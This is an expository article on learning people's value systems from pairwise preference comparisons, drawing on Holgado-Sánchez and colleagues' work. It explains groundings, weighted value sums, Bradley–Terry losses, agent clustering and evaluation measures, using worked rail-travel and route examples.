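# Learning Value Systems from Each Agent's Pairwise Preferences: The Data, Its Assumptions and Its Collection

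## Values, value systems and grounding

Value system learning is a line of research in AI alignment. It aims to use people's comparisons between concrete options to work out what a value such as comfort or fairness means in a given setting and how much that value matters to each person. Software can then use the result to rank options on a person's behalf.

A route planner for one country's rail passengers is a convenient example. Nearly all of the passengers would like to arrive sooner, pay less and travel in more comfort, but a consultant on the way to a client and a student on the way home will trade these goods at different rates, so a list of trips that suits one will annoy the other. To rank trips for the student, the planner needs a description of what speed, cost and comfort mean for train travel, and of how much of one the student would give up to get more of another. Holgado-Sánchez,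 Billhardt and colleagues (2025) tried their method on rail passengers in Switzerland in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, and most of the vocabulary below is theirs.

### The terms

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) adopts an existing definition of values as "human abstract concepts that guide behaviour" and gives each value a label, such as "efficiency" or "fairness". A computer can't use the label alone, so someone has to specify which options rank above which according to that value.

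The things to rank are the options. For a route planner they are trips; for a government they might be the outcomes of its possible policies. The agent is the person whose preferences the program records. (In some studies a simulated person or an AI system takes that place.)

A grounding gives each value label its meaning by ranking the options from those that serve the value worst to those that serve it best. This is easy for low cost, since cheaper trips rank higher. Comfort is harder to ground because it is not obvious whether a direct train that runs every two hours should rank above a journey with one change that runs every fifteen minutes. An alignment function expresses such a ranking in numbers, with higher scores for options that serve the value better.

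A value system is an agent's ranking of the same options by all the listed values together. Value weights determine how much each value counts in that ranking. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so an agent may be indifferent to a value but cannot want less of it.

In symbols, let V = {v₁, …, vₘ} be the list of value labels and E the set of options. For each value vᵢ the grounding contains a ranking ≼ᵢ, where e ≼ᵢ e′ means that option e′ serves the value at least as well as option e. The alignment function Aᵢ assigns a real number to every option in such a way that

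e ≼ᵢ e′ exactly when Aᵢ(e) ≤ Aᵢ(e′).

Put side by side, the m functions form the grounding function G(e) = (A₁(e), …, Aₘ(e)), which turns each option into a row of m scores. The value system of agent j is one more ranking, ≼ʲ, and the weights w₁, …, wₘ represent it if the weighted total

T(e) = w₁A₁(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e)

puts the options in the same order, that is, if e ≼ʲ e′ exactly when T(e) ≤ T(e′).

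The rankings in these definitions are weak orders, which allow ties but require every pair of options to be comparable. They cannot represent someone who finds a cheap trip and a restful one impossible to compare, although Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that human preferences may be incomplete in this way. The general definition permits any rule that combines the scores into one number, but they use only weighted sums because these are simple and people can read them.

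### A faster route that loses

In a worked example from the 2026 paper on agents, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a motorway route that takes slightly longer but uses much less fuel. The driver considers two values, efficiency and sustainability, and gives efficiency twice the weight. The efficiency score is the negative of the travel time and the sustainability score is the negative of a fuel cost, so scores nearer zero are better.

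| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The motorway scores higher, although it is slower and the driver cares more about speed, because in a weighted sum a large gain on a less important value can make up for a small loss on a more important one. The city route leads by 0.3 on efficiency, which the double weight turns into 0.6, but the motorway leads by 0.8 on sustainability. Efficiency would need more than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability (0.8 divided by 0.3) for the city route to score higher. Some earlier systems instead apply values in strict order of importance, and under such a rule this driver would take the city route.

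Whether somebody cares "twice as much" about one value as about another depends on how the values are scored. Dividing the weights by their sum makes no difference, since weights of 2/3 and 1/3 order the routes exactly as weights of 2 and 1 do. But changing the units of a score can change the order, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn about this. Suppose that the designer measures fuel in a unit twice as large. The sustainability scores become −1.0 and −0.6, and each value still ranks the two routes as before. But weights of 2 and 1 now give totals of −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the motorway, so the city ranks first. The driver still prefers the motorway and has the same exchange rate between time and fuel, so the designer would have to give the two values equal weight to describe the same person. One can therefore compare two people's weights only if the same alignment functions were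 used for both.

A route is also a series of steps, and some later work builds on this. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses whole trajectories, meaning sequences of situations and actions, as its options and scores each one by adding up the scores of its steps. In the route example, each stretch of road would contribute its own travel time and fuel. Because the agent's total is a weighted sum, adding up the stretches first gives the same result as weighting the values first. A designer can therefore combine a step's several scores into one reward, which reinforcement learning (training a program by numerical rewards) ordinarily needs.

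### Why learn these quantities, and why from each person

A designer could write all of this down by hand, and for travel time and price the result might be perfectly good. Comfort and fairness are harder to specify. Fairness, for example, can mean a balance of give and take in one context and an equal division of the workload in another. If the formula in the software differs from what people mean by the label, the software still optimises the formula, a problem usually called misspecification. The 2026 paper on societies attributes this risk to the fact that values depend on context, emerge socially and change over time.

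One could instead ask people for numerical ratings. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object that existing methods of this kind are demanding, since every agent has to estimate how well every possible decision serves every value. Comparisons are much easier to make. A passenger who could not rate a trip's comfort numerically can often say which of two trips is more comfortable, and an alignment function can then be learned from many such answers.

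Pooling everyone's comparisons is the simplest way to use them, but the pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose the planner offers a fast trip, a cheap trip and a comfortable trip, and each scores 1 on its own value and 0 on the other two, so that a trip's total is the weight of its value. The consultant gives time a weight of 0.5, comfort 0.3 and cost 0.2. A pensioner gives comfort 0.5, cost 0.3 and time 0.2. The student gives cost 0.5, time 0.3 and comfort 0.2. In the pooled comparisons, the fast trip beats the comfortable trip, the comfortable trip beats the cheap one, and the cheap one beats the fast one, each by two votes to one. No single score per option can reproduce such a cycle, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Averaging the weights does not help either, because it gives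 each value a weight of one third. That describes a passenger who is indifferent between the three trips, whereas each of these passengers has a clear order of preference.

The example is contrived, but pooling also lost information about the real passengers. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fitted a single value system to all the Swiss travellers in their data, comfort received nearly all the weight, possibly because it was the value whose meaning their model had some freedom to learn. When they allowed three value systems, most travellers still fell into a group that put comfort first, but a smaller group put time first and another put cost first. The pooled record contained these minorities' answers but didn't show which answers came from the same person. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the population has three groups with different priorities or consists of people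 who waver between them. Separate records keep that information, but each person supplies few answers, which is one reason to look for groups of agents who can share a set of weights instead of estimating a new set for everybody.

### Where grounding fits in value inference

The work belongs to a larger programme. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide the task of finding out what people value into three steps:

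- Value identification finds the values that matter in a given context.
- Value system estimation finds out how each person ranks those values.
- Value system aggregation combines the individual value systems into one for the whole society.

Each step has its own difficulties. In identification, ready-made lists of basic human values tend to be too general for practical use, and workshops with the people concerned usually reach only a few of them. Estimation has traditionally relied on surveys, which critics say detach priorities from context. Someone may rank freedom above safety in general but reverse the order during a pandemic. The result of aggregation depends on which ethical principle is chosen. One rule puts the consensus as close as possible to the majority, while another minimises its distance from the person it suits least. Liscio and colleagues add that where people cluster around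 several positions, a single consensus may represent nobody, as happened with the consultant, the pensioner and the student.

None of the three steps produces a grounding. Even if all of them go well and the planner has a reliable record that the student ranks cost first, then time, then comfort, it still cannot rank two trains, because nothing in the record connects the word "comfort" to changes and waiting times. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write in the 2026 paper on societies that value inference does not cover value learning, by which they mean finding out from human examples how well particular decisions serve a value. Their method learns the grounding and estimates the value systems together, and it yields a separate value system for each group instead of one aggregate for the whole society.

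They also assume that a whole society can share one grounding, at least approximately, while the weights differ from person to person. Medicine is their example of a field where people largely agree on what the relevant values mean. If the consultant and the pensioner choose different trains, they may care about comfort to different degrees, or they may mean different things by it. Assuming a shared grounding attributes the whole difference to the weights. It also makes the weights comparable, for the reason shown by the change of fuel units. The 2025 paper concedes that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies.

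The method also takes the list of value labels as an input rather than learning it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues state that somebody must have carried out value identification beforehand and that labels for all the relevant values are available. If a relevant value is missing, the method can attribute a choice to the wrong value. For example, a driver might pick the motorway because city traffic frightens her. If safety is not on the list and the program has only efficiency and sustainability to work with, it can account for her choice only by giving sustainability more weight. It will then recommend fuel-saving routes to her, even though she never cared about fuel.

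### Origins in paired comparison

The idea of measuring values by asking people to compare things two at a time is about a century old. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone reported an experiment with 266 students at the University of Chicago. He listed 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and printed all 171 possible pairs. The students underlined the offence they thought more serious in each pair, and had to pick one even if the two seemed equal.

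Thurstone reasoned that he could infer distances from proportions. If 90 per cent of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and only 55 per cent call B worse than C, then A and B must lie further apart on a scale of seriousness than B and C do. He calculated a position for every offence from the full table of proportions, and found that these positions reproduced the proportions fairly well. The scale implied, for instance, that 83 per cent of the students would rate seduction as worse than forgery, and 82 per cent had done so, though for an occasional pair the error reached 8 or 9 percentage points.

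In present terms, Thurstone had built an alignment function for one quality, seriousness, from answers that showed which item in a pair was more serious but not by how much. His theory describes a single observer who judges the same pair many times and wavers a little each time, but he pooled one set of judgements from each of 266 people. He called this "a weak point in the argument" and defended it by pointing to the good fit. That fit does not settle the matter, because an 82 per cent majority in the pooled data could mean that every student wavers or that 18 per cent of them firmly disagree.

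Most current work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two options' scores into the probability that one beats the other. According to Fang and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate the strength of players from the results of their games, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. For decades it was used mainly outside ethics. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable applications of paired comparisons.

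Machine learning researchers began using the Bradley–Terry model in earnest when Christiano et al. (2017) fitted a reward function to people's comparisons between pairs of behaviours, then trained a program to maximise that reward. Developers of language models later applied the same procedure to pairs of written responses. The resulting reward is a single score for what respondents preferred overall, and it is generally not tied to any particular value. Holgado-Sánchez et al. also use the Bradley–Terry model, but they fit a separate score for each named value and keep a separate record for each respondent.

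## The comparisons recorded for each agent

Each agent's record is a list of comparisons. In the 2025 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write each comparison as (e, e′, y), where e and e′ are two options and y is the agent's answer: 1 if it prefers e, 0 if it prefers e′, and 0.5 if it rates them equal. The record doesn't include how strongly the agent felt, how long it hesitated or its reasons.

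Each agent makes two kinds of comparison. In an alignment comparison, the agent judges two options on one named value, for example which of two trips is more comfortable. In an overall comparison, the agent says which option it prefers, taking all its values together, for example which trip it would rather take. If the values are speed, cost and comfort, each agent has four lists of comparisons, one per value and one for its overall preference. An agent's answers for the same pair can differ between lists. For example, a student may find the direct train more comfortable but prefer the one with two changes because it is cheaper.

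The 2025 paper keeps the lists separate, so an agent can judge some pairs for comfort and different pairs overall. In the 2026 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use one table per agent. Each row holds a pair of options, the overall answer and one answer per value, so an agent who sees a pair has to judge it overall and for every value. Neither format requires an agent to judge all possible pairs, or two agents to judge the same ones. Judging all of them would be a lot of work, since 20 trips make 190 pairs, and four questions about each would come to 760 questions per passenger.

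The 2026 paper on agents departs further from this format. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take the alignment comparisons from experts and let y be any number between 0 and 1, so that it also expresses how much better one option serves the value. For the driver who chose between the city centre and the motorway, with the city route written first, the graded answers would be about 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability, while the qualitative answers would be 1 and 0. Only the graded answers show that the motorway's lead on sustainability is larger than the city route's lead on efficiency. Few people can supply such numbers directly, so the paper suggests asking them to rate each option on a scale and converting the ratings.

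That paper also has no overall comparisons. It infers each agent's weights from observed behaviour, such as the routes a driver takes. However, it relies on comparisons for the grounding, because behaviour doesn't show how every pair of options compares. For example, if someone always picks a out of a, b and c, their choices don't show how b compares with c.

### Why the method needs both kinds of answer

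Two passengers compare three trips. A is fast and expensive, B is slow and cheap, and C is fairly fast and fairly cheap. The passengers will probably agree that A is the fastest and B the cheapest, so their alignment comparisons will be identical. Only their overall comparisons can show that one would book A and the other B.

Overall comparisons alone have the opposite defect. A program can learn from them to predict what people will book without learning anything about speed or comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on their Swiss rail data by training the neural network from their main experiment without the alignment comparisons. The resulting scores reproduced about 96 per cent of the average passenger's choices. But the parts of the network meant to score time, cost and comfort agreed with the alignment comparisons only about half the time or less, no better than chance.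 A planner built on such a model might offer the right tickets, but nobody could use it to find out how much comfort a passenger would give up for a lower fare.

Despite the word "grounding", the method fixes the scores using only the agents' answers, without any outside standard such as a physical measure of comfort. A comfort score is good to the extent that it orders pairs of trips as the agents ordered them for comfort, and a value system is good to the extent that its totals do the same for the overall comparisons. Simulations allow a further check. For the 2026 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues wrote the reward functions behind their simulated agents' answers, so they could compare the learned behaviour with the best behaviour under the true rewards. For real passengers, there is no true comfort score to look up. If they all answered the comfort questions with the price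 in mind, the program would learn a "comfort" score that partly reflected price but still fit the answers perfectly.

### Four measures of agreement

The basic measure is discordance, the share of an agent's comparisons that a model gets wrong. A model gets a comparison right if it gives the higher score to the option that the agent put first, or equal scores to two options that the agent rated equal. The size of the difference between the scores doesn't matter. If agent j has made nⱼ overall comparisons, the discordance of a value system with total score T is

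dⱼ(T) = (number of j's comparisons that T gets wrong) / nⱼ.

Coherence applies the same idea to the alignment comparisons. For one value, it is 1 minus the share of an agent's answers that the alignment function gets wrong, averaged over all agents. The coherence of the whole grounding is the average over the values. A coherence of 1 means that a single shared meaning for each value reproduces every agent's alignment comparisons. If coherence is low, the agents may mean different things by the value, they may have answered carelessly, or the program may lack information that the agents had about the options.

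Representativeness concerns the overall comparisons. The program assigns each of the N agents to one of the learned value systems, and

representativeness = 1 − (1/N) × (sum over agents of dⱼ(T), with T the total score assigned to agent j).

Conciseness measures how much the learned value systems differ from one another. To compare two of them, one finds the share of each agent's pairs that the two value systems order differently, then averages these shares over the agents. This calculation uses the pairs the agents judged but not their answers. Conciseness is the smallest such average among all the value systems that have at least one agent. The name is a little confusing, since a high value means that no two value systems are near-duplicates, not that there are few of them. Conciseness is undefined when there is only one value system.

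Representativeness and conciseness conflict. The easiest way to get high representativeness is to give every agent its own value system, but if any two of those systems order all the pairs the same way, conciseness drops to 0.

### Three trips and two agents

The three trips are enough to calculate everything except coherence by hand. Let their scores for speed and cheapness be A (1, 0), B (0, 1) and C (0.6, 0.6). Agent 1 prefers A to B, A to C and C to B. Agent 2 prefers B to A and B to C, and rates A and C equal. The first value system weights speed at 0.7 and cheapness at 0.3, so the totals are 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C. The second weights them at 0.2 and 0.8, so the totals are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6.

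| Pair (e, e′) | Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Higher total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Higher total with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 (A) | 0 (B) | A | B |
| A, C | 1 (A) | 0.5 (equal) | A | C |
| B, C | 0 (C) | 1 (B) | C | B |

Suppose first that both agents share the value system with weights 0.7 and 0.3. It reproduces all three of agent 1's answers, so its discordance with agent 1 is 0. It gets all three of agent 2's answers wrong, so its discordance with agent 2 is 1. Representativeness is 1 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Because representativeness is based on an average, a score of 0.5 doesn't imply that the value system fits both agents equally well.

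If agent 2 instead gets the value system with weights 0.2 and 0.8, that system reproduces both of agent 2's strict preferences but not the tie, so the discordance falls to 1/3. Representativeness rises to 1 − (0 + 1/3)/2, or about 0.83. The two value systems order all three pairs differently, so conciseness is 1, the highest possible.

Representativeness gives every agent the same influence, however many questions it answered. If agent 1 had answered 30 questions instead of three, and the model had reproduced all 30, the model would be right on 32 of 33 answers, or 97 per cent, but representativeness would still be 0.83. Equal weighting keeps agents who answered many questions from outweighing those who answered few, but it also means that one model error on an agent with three answers counts as much as ten errors on an agent with 30.

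Conciseness depends on the orderings, not the weights. A third value system with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the same order as the first, with A above C and C above B, as does any value system with a weight on speed above 0.6. If the program assigned a third agent with the same three pairs to the third value system, conciseness would fall from 1 to 0.

Something like this seems to have happened in one of the simulations in the 2026 paper on societies. Its 15 simulated firefighters weighed professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). On comparisons held back for testing, the new algorithm reached an average representativeness of 0.968 but an average conciseness of only 0.049, which means that the two most similar value systems disagreed on about one comparison in twenty. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that in this setting different weights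 often represent nearly the same preferences over the available courses of action. The number of value systems the algorithm finds is therefore a poor guide to how many kinds of people there are.

### Ties

The second value system failed on agent 2's tie because it gave A a total of 0.2 and C a total of 0.6. Any gap would have failed, because under the 2025 paper's definition a model reproduces a tie only if it gives both options exactly the same score. With the scores above, A and C tie only when speed has a weight of exactly 0.6. That weighting puts B last, so it gets agent 2's other two answers wrong.

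Different scores for C would solve the problem. Suppose that C still scores 0.6 for speed, but only 0.1 for cheapness. C is still slower and cheaper than A, and faster and more expensive than B, so the scores fit the alignment comparisons exactly as well as before. But with weights of 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for cheapness, A and C now both total 0.2, and the value system reproduces all of agent 2's answers. Agent 1's value system still ranks A above C above B, so representativeness is 1. Coherence is the same for both sets of scores, even though the new set fits the overall comparisons better. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a similar example with three options to argue that a program should not settle the grounding before looking for weights.

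The perfect result disappears if the weight on speed moves from 0.20 to 0.21, because A then totals 0.21 and C totals 0.205, and the tie counts as an error again. A program that finds its scores and weights by many small numerical adjustments will almost never produce exactly equal totals unless it has identical information about both options. An agent who rates a fifth of its pairs equal will therefore seldom have a discordance much below 0.2, however well the model describes the agent. Counting totals within, say, 0.01 of each other as equal could remedy this, but the published definition doesn't include such a tolerance.

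Missed ties seldom affect which value system suits an agent best, because nearly every candidate misses the same ones. The fitting procedure also makes some use of a tie by drawing the two scores together, although the measure still counts nearly equal scores as a miss. But these misses lower representativeness, so comparing it between two surveys is misleading if one offered "equal" as an answer and the other forced a choice.

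The 2026 paper on societies defines discordance slightly differently, which creates another problem. Its formula checks whether the agent and the model agree that the second option is at least as good as the first. An agent who rates A and C equal accepts that statement in either order. Suppose that C has its original scores again, so that agent 2's value system ranks it above A. The model then agrees with the agent if the pair is recorded as A, C, but disagrees if it is recorded as C, A, which counts as an error. Taken literally, the formula therefore makes the representativeness in the example either 1 or 0.83, depending on the order of the pair. This is probably an accident of notation, since the accompanying explanation describes counting pairs on which the two preferences differ.

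A tie is also different from a missing answer. For the Swiss rail data, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed "no preference" for comfort when one trip had fewer changes and the other ran more often, as in 28 per cent of the pairs. They let the model order these pairs either way, and reported a coherence of 1 for comfort. That would be practically impossible if the pairs counted as ties, so the calculation evidently excludes them.

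### Agents who judged different pairs

We can measure how similar two agents are by counting the questions they answered in the same way, but only if they judged some of the same pairs. In the Swiss data, no two passengers did, because each saw different trips.

The method gets around this by comparing agents with value systems instead of with each other. A value system can rank any two trips, so its discordance with each agent can be calculated on that agent's own list. The program then puts two agents in the same group if the same value system suits both. According to the supplement to the 2025 paper, this rules out clustering measures that need the distance between two agents, leaving only those that use distances between an agent and a value system or between two value systems.

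Whether two agents have different value systems can also depend on the grounding. Suppose agent 1 had answered only that it prefers A to B, and agent 2 only that it prefers B to C. With C at (0.6, 0.6), no single set of weights fits both answers, because the first needs a weight on speed above 0.5 and the second needs one below 0.4. The agents therefore belong in different groups. With C at (0.6, 0.1), a weight of 0.55 on speed fits both answers, and the agents can share a value system. Their answers are the same in both cases, and both sets of scores agree with all the alignment comparisons.

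### What a weak order requires

The definitions assume that each agent's preferences form a weak order, which means they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that every pair of options is comparable. Transitivity means that if e′ is at least as good as e, and e″ is at least as good as e′, then e″ is at least as good as e.

Completeness fails when an agent cannot compare two options. A pair missing from a finite record doesn't show this, since the agent may have a preference that nobody asked about. The format has no code for options an agent cannot compare, so the agent has to skip the question or answer 0.5, which wrongly records indifference. If someone is indifferent between a cheap trip and a restful trip, taking one franc off the cheap trip should make them prefer it. Someone who still can't choose after the discount wasn't indifferent. If the record contains 0.5 for both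 comparisons, along with a preference for the discounted trip over the same trip at full price, it violates transitivity.

Transitivity can fail in simpler ways too. One agent's answers about three trips can form a cycle, as the pooled answers of the consultant, the pensioner and the student did, and discordance then can't go below 1/3. An error is also unavoidable when an agent sees the same pair twice and answers differently. Ties can break transitivity when differences are small. A passenger may rate fares of 20 and 21 francs as equally cheap, and 21 and 22 as well, but call 20 cheaper than 22. How often real people answer in these ways is an empirical question.

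If no chain of answers leads from an option back to itself with a strict preference along the way, at least one weak order fits the record, and usually many do. An agent who has compared only A with B and C with D, for example, has given no information about how A ranks against C. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore require a chain of comparisons between any two options in the data when they prove that graded comparisons determine the scores for a value up to a constant. With qualitative answers, the order can remain undetermined even when such a chain exists. If an agent prefers both A and C to B, those answers don't show how A ranks against C.

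Even a consistent agent may be impossible to represent with weights. Agent 2's answers form a weak order, with B first and A and C tied for last. But if C scores 0.6 on both values, its total is 0.6 whatever the weights. The totals of A and B always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or less, and C cannot be last or tied for last. The discordance of 1/3 that remains for agent 2 is the same as for an inconsistent agent whose three answers form a cycle.

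## From comparisons to alignment scores and value weights

An agent's record contains answers but no scores or weights, so a program has to work these out. It starts with arbitrary numbers, calculates how badly they fit the answers, and changes them a little at a time to improve the fit. Discordance, the share of wrong comparisons, can't guide these small changes because it changes only when two options swap places. If the direct train needs 0.2 more comfort points to overtake its rival, adding 0.1 brings it closer but leaves discordance the same. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore use the Bradley–Terry model to get a measure of fit that responds to small changes.

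### Scores, probabilities and losses

Given an alignment function A, the model sets the probability that an agent ranks option e above option e′ at

p(e, e′) = exp A(e) / (exp A(e) + exp A(e′)).

This is the same as 1/(1 + exp(−g)), where g = A(e) − A(e′) is the gap between the two scores. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probability unchanged. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of −1 gives 0.27. Conversely, a probability p corresponds to a gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). For overall comparisons, the program uses the weighted totals T(e) and T(e′) instead of the alignment scores.

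The cross-entropy loss then measures how badly the probability p fits an answer y:

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

| Gap in favour of e | p | Loss if the agent chose e | Loss if it answered "equal" | Loss if it chose e′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 2.51 | 5.01 |

When the agent chose e, a wider gap lowers the loss, but by less and less. When it chose e′, the loss grows almost linearly with the gap. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

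To reduce the loss, the program changes the gap in proportion to y − p. If the agent chose e and the model gives e a probability of 0.73, the gap widens by an amount proportional to 0.27. At a probability of 0.99, that amount is proportional to only 0.01, so pairs that the model already gets clearly right have little influence.

The loss formula in the 2025 paper has ln p in both terms, which appears to be a misprint. The terms would then add up to −ln p whatever the agent answered, so the program would raise the score of whichever option was listed first. The 2026 paper on agents has ln(1 − p) in the second term, as above.

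### Networks, weights and groups

Each value has its own neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers, that calculates the scores. For the rail data, each network scores a trip from its travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). It has three hidden layers of 16, 24 and 16 units, and its output is always negative, so the best possible score is close to zero. Because the networks work from a trip's features, they can also score trips that nobody has compared.

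The comfort network receives the same four features as the other two networks and no definition of comfort. It differs from them because its loss uses the comfort comparisons. All agents share the same networks. This is how the program implements the assumption of a shared grounding.

The weights belong to groups of agents. For each group the program stores one unrestricted number ωᵢ per value and converts these numbers into weights with the softmax formula:

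wᵢ = exp ωᵢ / (exp ω₁ + … + exp ωₘ).

For example, if the stored numbers are 1, 0 and −1, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are always positive and sum to one, so the program can adjust the stored numbers freely without breaking the rules for value weights. A weight can get very close to zero but never reach it.

The program also has to find out which agents belong together. It can't group them without knowing the groups' weights, and it can't fit those weights without knowing who is in each group. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapt a procedure from MaxMin-RLHF, an algorithm by Chakraborty and colleagues, which alternates between two steps:

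1. **Assign.** Put each agent in the group whose value system best fits that agent's overall comparisons.
2. **Refit.** Keep the groups fixed and adjust the networks and weights to reduce the loss.

Suppose two groups start with weights on speed of 0.55 and 0.45. The consultant's answers fit the first group slightly better, and the student's fit the second. Refitting raises the first group's weight on speed and lowers the second's. A passenger who barely belonged to the first group may now fit the second better and move there at the next assignment. Small initial differences can grow into distinct groups in this way. Like representativeness, the loss gives every agent the same influence, regardless of how many comparisons it made.

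The program assigns agents to groups only by fit, and an extra group nearly always fits some agent slightly better. On the Swiss data, the program used every group it was allowed. To keep the groups distinct, the refitting step subtracts from the loss the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two most similar groups. This divergence measures how far apart the groups' probabilities for the same pairs are, and is zero when they are identical. It is used in place of conciseness, which changes only in jumps. The program can therefore lower its loss by exaggerating the difference between two groups, even where the agents' answers give little evidence for it.

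After an unlucky start, alternating between the two steps can also get stuck on a grouping that no single reassignment improves, even though a quite different grouping would fit better. A second algorithm therefore keeps several candidate solutions in memory, between four and eight in the rail experiments with more than one group. It repeatedly picks one, favouring the better ones, and sometimes alters it at random by dissolving a group, creating a new one or adding noise to the networks and weights. It then refits the candidate and stores the result, discarding poor solutions when the memory is full.

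To rank candidates with equally good groundings, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide conciseness by 1 minus representativeness, a ratio adapted from the Dunn index in cluster analysis. In the earlier example of three trips and two agents, the two value systems had a conciseness of 1 and a representativeness of 5/6, which gives a ratio of 6. Adding a near-duplicate that never disagreed with one of them would reduce the ratio to 0, however well it represented its members. The 2026 paper on societies instead uses (1 − representativeness)/(1 + conciseness), where lower is better. Near-duplicates still worsen this score, but better representativeness improves it even when conciseness is 0.

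### Putting coherence first

The overall comparisons affect both the networks and the weights, because the totals depend on both. If a program only minimised the loss on bookings, the "comfort" score would drift, as happened when Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues left out the alignment comparisons. Their definition of the problem rules this out by limiting the search to the groundings with the highest achievable coherence. Among these, the program should look for the one that allows the best groups and weights.

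In practice they add a penalty for each value to the loss on the overall comparisons:

total loss = L(overall) + λ₁L₁ + … + λₘLₘ.

Lᵢ is the loss on the alignment comparisons for value i, and λᵢ is a multiplier that sets how much this loss counts. In the rail experiments every multiplier starts at 0.01, so the alignment comparisons count for little at first. Whenever a value's coherence is below its best level so far, its multiplier rises by 0.005 times the current loss. If the loss stays at 0.4, each rise is 0.002 and the multiplier passes 1 after 500 rises. By then an error on this value's alignment comparisons counts at least as much as an error on the overall ones. If coherence stays at its best level, the multiplier slowly shrinks.

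The formula in the 2025 paper subtracts the penalties instead of adding them, which also appears to be a misprint. With a minus sign, the program would reduce the total by making the grounding worse. The paper also says the program raises the multipliers to maximize the total, but with a minus sign the total would be largest when the multipliers were zero.

The rule for raising the multipliers uses coherence because the loss has no useful target. The paper's derivation requires every Lᵢ to be zero, but a tie has a loss of at least 0.69, and the loss for a strict preference approaches zero only as the gap becomes infinite. The rule instead compares coherence with its previous best, so the growing penalty protects the coherence already reached but doesn't guarantee that the program will find a better grounding. The protection seems to matter, since coherence for travel time was only 0.64 in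 a single-group run on the rail data where the multipliers stayed at 0.01.

### What the direction of a preference leaves open

A simpler plan would be to fit the networks to the alignment comparisons, freeze them, and then look for weights. The earlier three-option counterexample, from the supplement to the 2025 paper, shows how this can fail. An agent ranks option A above C above B on the first value, and B above C above A on the second. Overall, it prefers A to B and B to C.

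| Option | Scores in grounding 1 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Scores in grounding 2 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.60 | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.40 | (0, 1) | 0.40 |
| C | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.30 | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.46 |

Both groundings reproduce every alignment comparison, so both have a coherence of 1. In grounding 1, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 also reproduce the agent's overall ranking. In grounding 2, the same weights put C above B, and no other weights do better, because the ranking requires two incompatible conditions. A beats B only if w₁ > w₂, but B beats C only if w₂ > 0.3w₁ + 0.7w₂, which simplifies to w₂ > w₁.

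C can't come last in grounding 2 because its scores there are 30 per cent of A's plus 70 per cent of B's. Its total is therefore always the same weighted average of their totals, which can't be lower than both. More generally, with A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1), C can come last only if its two scores add up to less than 1. The alignment comparisons only restrict each of C's scores to between 0 and 1, so they don't determine whether the sum is less than 1.

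A program that freezes the grounding first may choose the wrong one. Fitting everything together uses the overall comparisons to choose between equally coherent groundings. On the rail data, this raised the representativeness of a single value system from 0.75 to 0.81.

The drawback of joint fitting is that a value's scores no longer depend only on what agents said about that value. Within the limits set by the alignment comparisons, the program picks scores that let a weighted sum fit the agents' overall preferences, which can hide that an agent doesn't weigh its values this way. This is harder to hide with many agents. Suppose a second agent gives the same alignment answers but ranks C first overall. Its ranking requires C's scores to add up to more than 1, while the first agent's requires a sum below 1, so no shared grounding fits both agents, whatever their weights.

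Even the right grounding doesn't determine the weights. In grounding 1, C's total is always 0.3, so any first weight between 0.5 and 0.7 reproduces the agent's ranking. An agent who weighs the values almost equally would therefore give the same answers as one who gives the first value more than twice the weight of the second.

### Scores without a natural scale

Changing the fuel unit in the driver's example showed that weights are meaningless without the units of the scores. A person who designs the scores at least knows their units, but when a program learns the scores from comparisons that don't record strength of preference, the units depend on features of the data and training unrelated to anyone's priorities.

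When passengers all agree that a 20-franc ticket is cheaper than a 21-franc ticket, the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.13 as the gap between the two cheapness scores grows from 1 to 2, and it keeps falling as the gap grows further. More generally, if a set of scores puts every pair in the order the agents gave, with no ties, doubling all the scores lowers the loss on every pair. Because the scores can always be doubled again, no set of scores is best, and only the length of training and the design of the network limit how wide the gaps become.

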